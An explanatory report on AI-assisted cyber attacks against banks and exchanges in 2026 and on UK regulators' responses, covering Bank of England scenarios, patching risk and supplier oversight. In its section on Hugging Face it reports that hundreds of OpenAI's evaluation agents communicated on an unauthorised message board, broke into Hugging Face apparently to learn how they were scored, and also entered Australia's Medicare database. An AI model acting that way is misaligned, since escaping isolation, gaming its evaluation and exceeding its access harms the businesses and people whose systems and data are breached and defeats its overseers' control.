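The attacker did not need to be very capable, because the firms had left easy ways in. According to Pape (2026), in *AI-linked hacks hit Korean banks through loan-agent sites*, the break-ins went through websites for loan agents, apparently because of lapses in ordinary cyber hygiene. Regulators found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 firms they reviewed, nearly a quarter. Shinhan Bank said about 25,000 customers were affected, while KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 and Hana Bank 89. If the same attacker used the same tools on all three banks, the difference probably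 came from what each had left exposed.

South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said that AI now lets people hack "with ease even without specialized skills". The case partly supports him. A competent human could have used any one of these entry points, but would have needed much longer to find and test them at 16 firms. Lee said only that "signs have emerged" of AI agents in at least some of the attacks.

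Smalley called this the first known case of AI agents hacking the financial sector. Whether it was the first may depend on the definition, since the Chinese spies' targets in 2025 included financial institutions.

### Reports from other banks and exchanges

The most worrying report for banks comes from India. Its national cyber emergency team, CERT-In, warned in November 2026 that AI-assisted attackers were abusing trusted business processes to trigger unauthorised payments at financial and technology firms, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026). CERT-In is a government body with no product to sell, so its warning deserves more weight than a vendor's. The warning also concerns payments, whereas the South Korean attacks yielded only records.

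US banks discovered in October that AI agents they had not vetted were getting into customers' accounts (Hale (2026), *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts*). The writer Gary Marcus, citing an Axios article, described this as American banks "taking hits" from AI agents (Marcus (2026), *Breaking news*). But unvetted agents are not necessarily criminal, and some could belong to customers who have given an assistant their password and asked it to sort out their budget. That would not be a break-in, though banks have good reason to dislike it and it makes real intruders harder to spot.

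Marcus also cited The Information's reporting on Cybercartel, a Latin American hacking group that uses AI agents. He pointed out that such groups do not need the most advanced technology, which is consistent with what CrowdStrike found in South Korea.

AI has more clearly helped to steal money when criminals used it to deceive a firm's staff or customers. On 12 November the FBI blamed North Korea for a second scheme, FaceStealer, which had taken $400 million in cryptocurrency over 18 months. The Associated Press said the scheme combined hijacked messaging accounts with deepfake videos. The technique resembles the scams on individuals, but these victims hold far more money.

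### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without a criminal directing them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how OpenAI was scoring the cyber evaluation they were taking.

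Nobody appears to have told the agents to attack the company, and they were not trying to make money, so the case should not be included in counts of AI-assisted crime. It is still evidence of capability, because Hugging Face is a real business, whereas the laboratory tests mostly used simulated networks with nobody defending them. A criminal with similar agents could give them a worse goal, but would also need the computing power to run hundreds of them.

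In September Australian officials said that OpenAI's agents had also got into the database of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, which holds personal data on most of the population. OpenAI took several weeks to tell them and then wrote to a general public email address, according to Smalley. It has since apologised and promised to give notice faster.

The Hugging Face break-in did not affect the financial industry directly, but Crosman (2026), in *OpenAI models' Hugging Face breach is a red flag for bankers*, treats it as a warning to banks that are introducing AI agents. An agent inside a bank starts with legitimate access, so it could do damage without breaking in.

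### Why is it hard to tell whether AI was involved?

Code, like a phishing email, doesn't show whether a person or a model wrote it, and an exploit works the same way in either case. Investigators can be fairly sure that an attacker used AI only if they have records of the model's work, as Anthropic did in 2025, or if the attacker leaves some tools behind, as in South Korea. Careful attackers avoid leaving either, so the known cases probably over-represent careless attackers.

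Speed is poor evidence that criminals used AI, because they were writing scripts long before language models existed. After the Binance theft, the money moved to a new wallet every 25 seconds, through about 12,000 wallets in all. This looked like the work of an AI agent, but Greig reported that Tom Robinson of Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, thought it was more likely ordinary automation supervised by people.

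Early explanations are often wrong too. The day after the theft, UK Finance's director of financial crime told Radcliffe that users' own device security would have played a part. Binance's report instead described a series of breaches of its engineers' computers. In *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026), a commentator warned of a coming "bloodbath of AI hacking" that same day, four days before Binance explained how the thieves had got in. The commentator acknowledged that nobody had confirmed the attackers' use of AI, but thought it likely because they had beaten one of the world's best-defended exchanges. The same argument would have been grounds to suspect AI in every large theft of the past decade.

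Many of the people who comment on these attacks gain from blaming AI. Changpeng Zhao, Binance's founder, said after the theft that "AI is just making hacking so much easier now". *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) interprets this as blaming AI for the breach. He also told the Oxford Union that crypto firms suffer three or four hacks a day as AI helps attackers (Ingham, 2026, *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day*). He may be right about the trend, but a company looks less careless if it lost to a powerful new technology than if an engineer ran a stranger's code on a work computer. Security companies sell protection against AI attacks, and AI developers' reports of misuse also advertise how capable their models are.

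These claims then enter databases. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects news of AI incidents and summarises it with AI. OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026) put more than $600 million of thefts under that heading by April. The KelpDAO theft, which the FBI attributes to TraderTraitor, accounts for nearly half of that sum. OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Forces Secret Network Migration to Arbitrum* (2026) classed a $4.7 million theft as an AI incident because an article had said that AI models were making old code easier to analyse and exploit. That general claim is thin evidence that the thieves used AI, and a total built from such entries would be nearly meaningless, however large.

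Under-reporting distorts the record in the opposite direction, because firms and their staff have good reasons to keep a break-in quiet. Segal pointed out that an employee tricked by a fake job interview can't report it without admitting to having looked for another job. He had no information that this happened at Binance. He recommends that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone who owns up.

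Nobody can say with confidence what share of break-ins now involve AI, or how fast that share is growing. The NCSC dealt with 204 nationally significant cyber incidents in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before, but this total covers serious attacks of every kind, whatever tools the attackers used. Europol's 2025 assessment of organised crime described AI as speeding it up, but that isn't a measure of how much. According to reports, the FBI named a culprit in its statements on Binance but didn't mention AI.

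### New attacks or faster old ones?

The public evidence suggests that criminals have mostly used AI to speed up old methods of attack. In 2025 and 2026 they stole passwords, invented recruiters, planted malicious adverts and probed neglected websites. AI let them do some of this more quickly, against more targets and with less skill. In May 2025 the NCSC had judged that AI would mainly improve existing methods over the following two years.

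The growth in North Korea's thefts may not show anything more. Its average haul per attack rose from $50 million in 2021 to $185 million in 2026, according to figures from the tracing company Chainalysis that Greig quoted. Chainalysis published the figures the weekend after the Binance theft. If the 2026 average includes the Binance theft, that one theft explains much of the rise.

Two developments do look new. Attackers have started to use the AI tools that companies give their staff, although Binance is the only large example and the details are vague. Agents have also carried out an intrusion largely by themselves. In the same 2025 assessment, the NCSC thought fully automated, advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027. The Hugging Face break-in came close to one by accident in July 2026, but no publicly known criminal has matched it.

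This is moderately good news for banks, because they already know how to defend against familiar attacks. Better care of neglected websites would probably have stopped much of what happened in South Korea, whichever model the attacker used. But a bank can no longer assume it is too small or obscure to be attacked. Bailey's phrase about the "speed, scale and economics" of cyber risk describes the South Korean attacks well. It fits the Binance case less well, because the thieves spent from June to October preparing to rob a single company.

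## How could cyber attacks threaten the whole financial system?

A cyber attack on one bank is usually a problem only for that bank, but it threatens the whole financial system if other firms can no longer make payments, or if customers and lenders lose faith in banks that were not attacked. No cyber attack has yet caused such a crisis, and the thefts and break-ins of autumn 2026 did not come close to causing one. But the Bank of England thinks frontier AI has significantly raised the risk, largely because so many firms depend on the same suppliers.

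### How does the damage spread?

Banks buy much of their technology from the same companies. They rent computing power from a few cloud providers, and their programs contain many of the same open-source components. An attacker who finds a flaw in one of these components can try to exploit it at every bank that uses the component. Breaking into a supplier may also let an attacker reach all its customers without attacking them separately. The UK government's *The value of resilience* warns that reliance on suppliers can make the disruption from an attack larger and more complex. The foreword to the European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) lists heavy reliance on a small cluster of providers among the factors that amplify operational risk. According to the Bank of England, the International Monetary Fund also emphasised these common dependencies in its May 2026 analysis of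 AI and cyber attacks.

A big cloud company probably defends its computers better than a small bank could defend its own, so sharing suppliers makes failures rarer, but it also makes each one much larger.

Firms are also linked by the money they owe each other. When two firms trade shares or bonds, a clearing house often stands between them and guarantees the deal. Settlement is the last step, when the money and securities change hands. Each firm relies on the payments it expects to receive that day, so a bank that cannot send money leaves others short even if their computers are working.

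The financial system also needs electricity and telecoms. A blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, which was not a cyber attack, left many shops able to take only cash. Attacks on ordinary companies can also harm banks, though more slowly, because a company that stops trading may miss its loan repayments. An attack in 2025 shut Jaguar Land Rover's factories for about five weeks, and the government agreed to guarantee a £1.5 billion loan to help the carmaker pay its suppliers. Bailey said in December 2025 that cyber had moved up the ranking of risks more sharply than anything else since the financial crisis, according to The Independent's *Cyber attacks among biggest risks to financial stability, Bank chief warns* (2025).

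Loss of confidence could do the most damage, because it can hurt firms that have no technical fault. A bank lends out most of its deposits, so even a sound one can fail if too many customers want their money back at once. A bank can usually say how much it has lost on a bad loan, but after a break-in it may not know for days which records the intruder read, copied or changed. Binance took five days to publish an account of its theft.

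A bank run can happen within a day. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day, though not because of hacking. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, has warned that AI agents could move deposits faster than banks can respond, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

### From one outage to missed payments

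Suppose three medium-sized banks use the same company's software to send payments. Each normally sends £2 billion and receives £2 billion at a steady rate between 8am and 4pm.

At 6am on a Monday, the software company finds an intruder in its systems. It can't tell what the intruder has changed, so at 8am it shuts the service down. The three banks can no longer send payments, but money still arrives in their accounts at the Bank of England. By midday each has received £1 billion and paid out nothing. Nobody has stolen any money, but the other banks are now £3 billion short between them.

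Most of the other banks have enough in reserve to carry on. But one was counting on the missing money to make its own payments, so it holds some of them back until it sees who has paid. This is sensible for that bank, but it passes the shortage on to banks that have never dealt with the software company.

The public notices in the afternoon, when a family cannot complete a house purchase and a factory's workers do not receive their wages. An investment fund that banks with one of the three cannot send the cash that a clearing house has demanded by 3pm. The fund is solvent, but the clearing house's rules may allow it to treat the missed payment as a default and sell the fund's investments, which would push prices down for everyone else who holds them.

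By evening the software company thinks it has removed the intruder but will not promise that every record is correct. If the three banks wait another day before reconnecting, each will have £4 billion of payments to send on Tuesday (£2 billion from Monday and £2 billion from Tuesday), or £12 billion in all. If they reconnect too soon, they may send wrong payments or let the intruder in.

Several measures could stop the trouble at each stage. The Bank of England can lend to banks that are short of cash, the clearing house can extend its deadline, and the three banks can send their largest payments by another route. These measures would probably contain a one-day failure at three banks, but they would be much less adequate for a week-long failure at thirty. A central bank can create unlimited money, but it cannot repair a supplier's software or identify which records are reliable.

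### The Financial Policy Committee's three scenarios

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) watches for risks to the whole UK financial system. Its July 2026 report sets out the three "indicative scenarios" for frontier AI described below, which differ in how fast the models improve, how fast criminals get hold of them and how fast firms adapt.

In the best scenario, models do not quickly get better at attacking, and criminals do not quickly gain the abilities that models already have. Large firms, their main suppliers and important open-source projects adapt fast enough to find and fix flaws before attackers can exploit them on a large scale, so the backlog of unfixed flaws stays roughly stable.

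Even in this scenario, firms have to keep patching at high volume, which takes money and staff from other work, and some patches cause outages. Firms may also come to depend on a few AI developers for their defences. The interruption to Mythos 5 in 2026 would have caused problems for a bank that relied on it. Attacks on companies outside finance may leave some of them struggling to repay loans, but the effect on banks is limited.

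In the middle scenario, models improve further but still cannot carry out reliable, fully autonomous attacks at scale on well-defended targets. Large firms, major suppliers and the authorities adapt, while smaller firms and less established suppliers lag behind. The danger then comes mainly from something many firms share, such as a small software supplier, a company that manages other firms' computers, or a telecoms network. An attacker may break into it, its owner may shut it down as a precaution, or all its customers may struggle to patch and restore their systems at the same time.

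A big bank could therefore do nearly everything right and still lose a vital service. Small firms often have simpler systems because they buy software instead of building it, but they have fewer security staff and less money to install patches quickly.

In the worst scenario, models become much better at cyber attacks and criminals obtain them quickly, either through a leak from a developer or because open-weight models catch up. Firms do not adapt in time, and the number of known but unfixed flaws rises sharply, including in software that firms across the sector buy from outside suppliers.

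Attackers can use the same flaw against several firms or suppliers at once, and firms may have to install patches before testing them properly. Suppliers may have more customers in trouble than they can help. The disruption could spread through payments, trading, clearing and settlement, and could weaken confidence in the wider system if nobody can judge the scale of the disruption as it happens.

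The first and third scenarios depend mostly on how quickly firms and suppliers fix flaws. The second is harder for a bank to prepare for because the weak point belongs to someone else. Bailey seems to have had this problem in mind in his August letter to the G20. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026) quotes his call for firms and technology providers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies".

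### Can patching cause a crisis without an attacker?

The FPC expects firms to patch security flaws faster and more often in all three scenarios. According to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026), the committee judged that patching could itself become "a source of systemic operational risk" by making errors and outages more likely across connected services.

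Part of the problem is the number of software changes a bank has to make. If one change in 500 causes an outage, a bank that makes 1,000 changes a month will average two outages a month. If it has to make 5,000, it will average ten, even if its engineers are as careful as before. If haste also doubles the failure rate to one in 250, it will average twenty.

If every bank installed the same faulty patch within a few days, the whole financial system could be at risk, whereas twenty small outages at one bank would only annoy its customers. Something similar happened in July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. The update was not a patch for a vulnerability, and no attacker was involved. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but people had to repair many of the computers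 by hand, which took days.

The usual precaution is to install a patch on a few machines first and wait to see whether anything breaks, but attackers can use that time to write an exploit. If AI cuts the time needed to do that from weeks to hours, testing for a week becomes much riskier for a bank. Any bank that ran PHP would normally have wanted plenty of time to test a change as large as October's patch.

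The other option is to switch the system off. *Central banks monitoring global cyber security threat* (Morina, 2026) reported on 22 October, the day after the PHP patches came out, that security agencies were urging organisations to update immediately or take systems offline. The threat was almost certainly the PHP flaws. Going offline may be the right decision for a payment company, but it causes the kind of outage in the example above, whereas a shop that takes its website down loses a day's sales.

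The FPC argues that testing and recovery have to speed up along with patching, not that firms should patch less. Serious flaws still need to be fixed, but a bank that buys an AI tool to find flaws without changing its testing team could become less reliable.

### What changed between the spring and November?

Financial firms were already worried about cyber attacks before the spring's AI models appeared. In the Bank of England's *Systemic Risk Survey Results* (2026), 82% of respondents named a cyber attack among the five risks that would have the greatest impact on the UK financial system, and 26% put it first. The 82% was slightly lower than the 85% recorded in the second half of 2025. The survey covered 57 firms and ran from 19 January to 16 February, about two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so it doesn't measure how firms reacted to the model.

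Other answers make the figure look less alarming. Some 93% of respondents were very or fairly confident in the stability of the system over the next three years, so most evidently thought it could survive the risks they had listed. About a third named AI as a top-five risk, but the concerns the Bank highlighted were AI companies' high share prices and job losses.

A later survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority asked directly about frontier AI. In that survey, 88% of responding firms expected the models' cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks over the following two years, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The difference from the earlier 82% does not show a rise, because the questions were different. The 88% also includes firms that expected only a moderate impact.

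The Bank's own view has changed more clearly. Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said in her June speech *Agents of change* that "we were surprised this Spring" and that more surprises should be expected. In its next Financial Stability Report, published on 26 November, the Bank of England said that frontier AI had continued to advance since July, notably in the sophistication of AI agents and open-weight models, and that this was making cyber and operational risks "a more prominent threat to financial stability".

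In July the Bank called open-weight models an important "medium-term issue", but by November it had singled them out as one of two areas of progress.

The Bank also added a danger that had barely featured in July's scenarios, which were about criminals using AI. It wrote that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control AI agents, whether they act individually or work together. The summary does not name the incidents, but the break-in at Hugging Face by hundreds of OpenAI's agents fits the description well. If the Bank is right, AI agents could attack a financial firm without any criminal having planned it.

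The November report also described deeper links across the financial system through shared technologies and providers, which are the main concern in the middle scenario. The Bank still judged the UK financial system to have been resilient.

### Which scenario do events since July resemble?

Events so far look most like a mild version of the middle scenario, with some features of the worst. The best scenario is probably no longer possible. It assumed that models would not rapidly gain further offensive ability, but GPT-6 Astra's attack on a browser suggests that they have. It also assumed that the backlog of unpatched flaws would stay roughly stable, but Anthropic's count of reported flaws with no known patch has grown sharply.

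PHP is the clearest example of the shared weakness in the middle scenario, because one component put a huge number of organisations at risk on the same day. The South Korean break-ins fit that scenario in a different way, because they suggest that defences are uneven. Neither case stopped payments across a country.

The technology's spread looks closer to the worst scenario, since the South Korean attacker apparently used models from two families that include open-weight models. But there is no public evidence that criminals are reliably breaking into well-defended banks at scale.

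The most useful missing figure is the size of the banks' own backlogs of unfixed vulnerabilities. Anthropic's totals cover open-source projects, so they don't show whether a bank has fixed everything that matters to it or is falling further behind each month. If regulators found that backlogs were growing sharply at several large banks, the worst scenario would describe the situation much better than it does now.

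### Why has it not happened yet?

Hackers have attacked banks for decades without causing a systemic financial crisis, which is a good reason for scepticism about the threat. Two attacks from 2023 help to explain why there has been no such crisis.

In January of that year, ransomware hit part of ION, a company whose software banks and brokers use to process derivatives trades. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something like an interest rate or a share price. The attack affected 42 clients. Some went back to processing trades by hand, and a US regulator had to delay its weekly figures on the market. Although the attack hit a shared supplier, the markets kept working because most firms still had their systems and the rest could manage slowly without them.

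That November, ransomware struck the US brokerage arm of ICBC, China's largest bank, and disrupted its settlement of trades in US government bonds. The brokerage reportedly sent settlement details by messenger on a USB stick. ICBC provided money to cover what the brokerage temporarily owed, and other firms took over some of the trades.

In both cases only one company was down, other firms had spare capacity, and someone could do the most urgent work by hand. Binance survived a far larger loss in 2026 partly because it could promise to repay its customers. CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024 hit many firms at once, but everyone soon knew the cause, and no attacker was trying to make things worse.

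Frontier AI could weaken some of these protections. AI agents make it easier to attack many firms in the same week, and faster attacks leave less time to isolate the first victim before others are hit. Messengers with USB sticks can replace one broker's systems for a while, but not a national payment system. Other protections, such as the central bank's power to lend and the clearing houses' power to move a deadline, do not depend much on the attacker's technology. The record of past attacks is therefore a good reason to doubt that a crisis is imminent, but it comes mostly from a period when skilled attackers were scarce.

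The timing of an attack may matter as much as its size. When markets are calm, banks will usually assume that a rival with a computer outage can still pay what it owes. They are less likely to assume this during a market panic, when the same outage could look like a sign that the rival has run out of money. In its July report, the Bank warned that cyber attacks could coincide with other stresses and amplify them. Such a combination seems more likely to cause a crisis than a cyber attack alone.

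Most criminals have little reason to bring down the whole financial system, because they need working banks and markets to move and spend what they steal. This has probably helped protect the system too. A hostile government might have a reason to attack it. Sir David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, told a Bank of England conference that efforts to destabilise the financial system were increasingly likely (Popowicz, 2026, *Ex-intelligence chief warns central banks to be vigilant*). A faulty patch or an AI agent that has escaped its test could also cause damage without anyone intending it.

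## What have banks been told to do, and are they ready?

British regulators have told banks to fix software flaws faster, watch their suppliers more closely and make sure they can restore vital services after an attack. They have made almost no new rules, because they think the existing ones cover this. Banks' readiness is harder to judge, but the most useful public evidence, a Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) review from September 2026, suggests that firms are finding flaws faster than they can deal with them.

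### Planning for disruption

The UK's rules on operational resilience assume that disruption will happen. A bank must try to keep intruders out, but it must also be able to keep its vital services running, or restore them, if intruders get in. Regulators call these "important business services", which Slaughter and May's *FCA shares cyber resilience insights from 2024 industry discussions* describes as services whose disruption could cause intolerable harm to consumers or put the integrity of markets at risk. Making payments is one example.

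For each service, the firm sets an "impact tolerance", usually measured in hours or days, which is the most disruption it could allow before the harm became intolerable. It then tests whether it could stay within that limit in "severe but plausible" scenarios. BCLP's *Cyber resilience in financial services* describes 2026 as the first full year in which firms must meet these expectations as a matter of routine.

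This approach suits frontier AI fairly well, since nobody has to predict which flaw a model will find next, but its weak point is the choice of scenario. A bank might show that it could recover from a data centre fire within a two-day limit, but an attack that corrupted both the main systems and the backups would be a much harder test. In his July letter to Hillier, Bailey wrote that frontier AI raises the bar for what counts as a severe but plausible scenario, because it is likely to make attacks faster, more complex and easier to repeat. A bank that passed its own tests in 2025 could therefore fall short in 2026 with the same systems.

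### The joint statement of May 2026

The Bank, the FCA and the Treasury issued a joint statement on 15 May, just over five weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In the text on the FCA website, they say that frontier models' cyber capabilities already exceed what a skilled practitioner could achieve, and that the models work faster, at greater scale and at lower cost. That was true of some tasks, but AISI's tests did not support it as a general claim, and Bailey was more careful in July. The statement groups its advice under five headings.

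The first is governance. Boards and senior managers should understand frontier AI well enough to set the firm's direction and oversee the people who manage its risks. They should also spend accordingly, particularly on systems that have reached the end of their life or that the supplier no longer supports. These systems may no longer get patches, so if a model finds a flaw in one, the bank may have to isolate or replace it. The three authorities also suggested that firms check their insurance.

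Firms should be able to rank and fix vulnerabilities more quickly, more often and in greater numbers, using automation where it makes sense. They are also supposed to limit the risk of outages while doing so, which is the difficult part.

The advice on third parties is that firms should know which outside applications, code libraries and services, including open-source software, their networks contain. Five months later, some organisations still had to spend the day of the PHP emergency working out whether they ran PHP.

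On protection, firms should control who has access to what, secure their networks and protect their data, so that attackers have fewer targets. They should also "consider adopting" automated and AI-enabled defences that can work about as fast as the attacks. It is unclear what "consider" requires. A small building society could reasonably decide against buying an AI tool, but the statement does not make clear whether its supervisor would accept that.

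For response and recovery, the authorities mostly referred firms to effective practices that the regulators had published in October 2025. Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE FCA and PRA joint publication effective practices cyber response and recovery* (2025) notes that the examples came mainly from large, complex firms. The most mature firms had stopped defining tolerable disruption by time alone and also considered the value and volume of what was delayed. That seems sensible, because a four-hour payments outage does much more damage on payday than on a quiet Sunday.

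The authorities added that they did not intend the statement to introduce new expectations. Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) still describes it as a clear signal of how the FCA expects firms to interpret the existing rules. A supervisor can ask a bank what it has done about each heading, so the statement has some force. But it contains no numbers or deadlines, so it is hard to show that a firm has failed to follow it.

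### From weeks to hours

The industry's own guidance is more specific about speed. It comes from the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), a body co-chaired by the Bank and UK Finance that brings together firms, regulators, the Treasury and the NCSC. According to A&O Shearman's *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026), the group warned on 4 June that firms may have to fix flaws in days, and in some cases hours, rather than weeks. It told them to put more emphasis on installing patches quickly, but to weigh this against the effect on services. CMORG expects to revise the guidance as the models improve.

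On 19 November, the regulators published a set of effective practices on AI. They said that advanced systems could let attackers exploit flaws within hours or days, rather than weeks or months as before. Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026) describes their main recommendation, a move from periodic patching to "exposure management". With periodic patching, a firm scans for known flaws, fixes them and scans again later. Exposure management means looking continuously for anything an attacker could use, including badly configured systems and gaps in security, starting with internet-facing systems and working inwards.

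The regulators also encouraged automatic patching where feasible, especially "hot" patching, which doesn't interrupt the service. This leaves attackers less time, but it adds to the FPC's worry that patching could cause outages across the system. The regulators were more cautious about AI tools, which can give different answers when they assess the same system twice, so people with the power to change the outcome need to check the results.

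On the same day, the Bank, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA opened the consultation on cyber risk that Bailey had promised in July. It runs until 26 February 2027. Shepherd (2026) reports in *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience* that the draft guidance explains how existing rules apply to cyber security and adds no regulations. The guidance is mainly for banks, building societies and insurers, though the regulators advised payment companies and investment exchanges to follow it too. The AI practices are not binding or part of the consultation. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, said that "our response shouldn't always be more rules" and that firms had asked for clarity about what good practice looks like.

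### CBEST and the 2027 stress test

The Bank's toughest test of a single firm's defences is probably CBEST, its penetration-testing framework. Testers study which attackers are likely to target the firm and how those attackers work, then try to break in the same way. The Bank is now updating CBEST to reflect what attackers can do with newer technology, according to Business Quarter. Testers need to imitate attackers closely, because a team that tries a few promising routes over several weeks will not show a bank how it would cope with software that tries hundreds in a night.

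CBEST tests firms one at a time, so the authorities use joint exercises to examine what would happen if several were in trouble at once. In October 2026, CMORG simulated the disruption of a global cloud provider. The Bank planned another exercise for December, in which financial authorities would practise coordinating their response to several simultaneous frontier AI incidents.

The biggest test will come in 2027, when the Bank includes a frontier AI scenario in its Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test. It wants to see how individual firms and the wider sector would respond and restore services, and how the disruption would affect financial stability. Bailey told Hillier that such tests would probably have to give more weight to simultaneous failures at many firms and to disruption that spreads through shared technology suppliers.

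A 2027 test is rather late for a problem that Bailey called urgent in April 2026. Models are improving so quickly that a scenario based on the attacks of late 2026 could look mild by the time the Bank publishes the results. The Bank could reduce this risk by assuming a stronger attacker than any yet seen.

### Rebuilding from nothing

In the July letter, Bailey also raised the possibility of going well beyond faster patching. The Bank was considering whether firms' current ability to recover was still adequate, or whether it should expect more of certain systems critical to UK financial stability.

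One option is a "bare metal rebuild" in an isolated environment. The bank takes blank computers, cut off from its normal network, and reinstalls everything from copies it trusts, starting with the operating system. It then restores its data and reconnects. Banks already keep standby systems, but these often copy the main system continuously, so they can copy an intruder's changes as well. A rebuild avoids this if the trusted copies are clean. It doesn't remove the flaw that let the intruder in, so the bank must also patch the rebuilt system before reconnecting it.

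The other is a "stand-in facility", a separate system that provides a minimum service while the main one is down. It might let customers withdraw limited amounts of cash and pay for food, but not offer mortgages or share dealing. Card networks already do something similar when they approve small payments for a bank whose computers are not responding.

The two options work best together. Suppose a bank can tolerate two days without payments, but a full rebuild takes six. The rebuild alone would leave it four days over its limit. A stand-in facility that started on the second day could cover the most important payments until the rebuild was finished. But the facility would need a recent and reliable record of every balance, which an attack may have put in doubt. It would also have to run on different software from the main system, or the same flaw could bring down both.

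Both would be expensive, and Bailey presented them only as possibilities. He also asked whether firms should share some defences and recovery arrangements. The November measures included no new rules requiring any of this.

### Oversight of suppliers

The government has moved further on suppliers. The Treasury can place a company under direct oversight as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the UK financial system, or confidence in it. The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026. The press release *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* lists them as the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Regulators can now demand information from these companies, assess their resilience, and make and enforce rules for them. The companies must also comply with six fundamental rules, according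 to Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’*.

The oversight applies only to services that matter to the whole financial sector. Banks remain responsible for the suppliers they choose, and the Treasury has said that designation implies no judgement about a supplier's quality or security. It also expects to designate only a small number of companies, which would leave out most of the suppliers that worry the FPC in its middle scenario, such as small software firms. ION, which suffered a ransomware attack that disrupted derivatives trading in 2023, was far smaller than Amazon. An open-source project such as PHP has no company behind it that the Treasury could sensibly designate. Bailey acknowledged part of this gap in July, when he wrote that the authorities must also be mindful of important suppliers that fall below the threshold.

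The Treasury may designate AI developers as critical third parties next. HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* (2026) quotes Hillier's view that the government may one day have to consider designating specific AI firms. It also describes the Mills Review, an independent report for the FCA, which predicts that much critical financial infrastructure will run on AI by 2030. From 18 March 2027, new rules will require firms to tell regulators about serious operational incidents and the suppliers they rely on, which should help regulators identify candidates for designation.

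The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which deals with industries other than banking, would extend the UK's cyber security law to data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' computers. In July, Bailey was optimistic that the bill would strengthen the critical sectors that banks depend on, "if effectively implemented". It had not yet become law by then, more than six months after the government introduced it in Parliament.

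### Are banks ready?

The FCA's review, which TLT's *Frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026) dates to 2 September, is the nearest thing to an answer. The FCA had asked firms how they were using, testing and preparing for frontier models. The main finding in the FCA's *Frontier AI cyber resilience* is that firms are discovering flaws faster than they can respond to them. Experts discard a substantial share of what the models report, but the remaining real flaws can still put heavy pressure on the teams that fix them.

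Firms also said that the choice of model mattered less than what surrounded it, including tools, controls, staff and the firm's knowledge of its own systems. Several described frontier AI as a stress test of their existing defences. It had exposed weak access controls, incomplete maps of how systems depend on each other, and slow repair processes. Some had also found that a model could combine several flaws rated low in severity into a serious route of attack. These firms increasingly rank flaws by the damage an attack could do to an important service, and less by each flaw's individual score.

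The review is limited because the FCA relied on what firms told it and did not publish the size of any firm's backlog. Firms that volunteer to discuss their use of frontier AI are probably better prepared than average, which makes the finding more worrying. But a firm that has started to find its hidden flaws is safer than one that has not looked, even if it feels less ready.

A survey by the Bank and the FCA suggests that managers have noticed the problem. Financial News reports that 64% of firms named vulnerability management and patching when asked where awareness of frontier AI had most increased management's attention. The figure doesn't show whether firms have put more engineers on the work or are fixing flaws faster.

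Firms are also reporting more cyber incidents. In October 2026 the FCA received its second-highest monthly number of reports in five years, 52% above the previous 18-month peak in May 2025. This is weak evidence about readiness. The PHP emergency happened in the same month and may have prompted extra reports, and firms may also have become better at spotting intruders.

It is also hard to judge banks' readiness from published test results. The regulators release general themes from CBEST but keep each bank's results secret, with good reason, because a list of weaknesses would help attackers. After its 2022 cyber stress test, which used a scenario of corrupted data in retail payments, the Bank of England accepted that rushing to complete payments on the same day could sometimes do more harm than finishing late. That lesson still applies, but the test predates the AI models in question.

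Large British banks are therefore probably ready for a serious attack on one of them, which the rules have made them practise for. They seem less ready for a long period of rapid patching, and nobody has shown that the sector could cope with attacks on many firms at once.

### When did British banks get the restricted models?

British banks started late with Mythos. JPMorganChase, an American bank, was among Anthropic's launch partners in April. Six weeks after the model first caused concern, British banks still could not use it to check their own systems, according to iTnews' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model*. Bailey said that Anthropic was willing to share the model on a trial basis, but that the matter had been "somewhat caught up in the process with the US administration".

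In early July, a reporter asked Bailey whether British banks now had access to Mythos. He replied that it tended to "differ week by week", according to the Bank of England transcript. He welcomed Mythos being available again and said the Bank was talking to Anthropic about how the arrangement would work. He did not name any bank that had the model, and no public list appears to exist.

That month the Bank also launched a forum for firms to share what they learn from using frontier AI in cyber defence. Business Quarter describes the members as institutions with access to advanced models, so some large British firms evidently had access to at least one by then. That model may not have been Mythos, because OpenAI had made GPT-5.5 broadly available in April.

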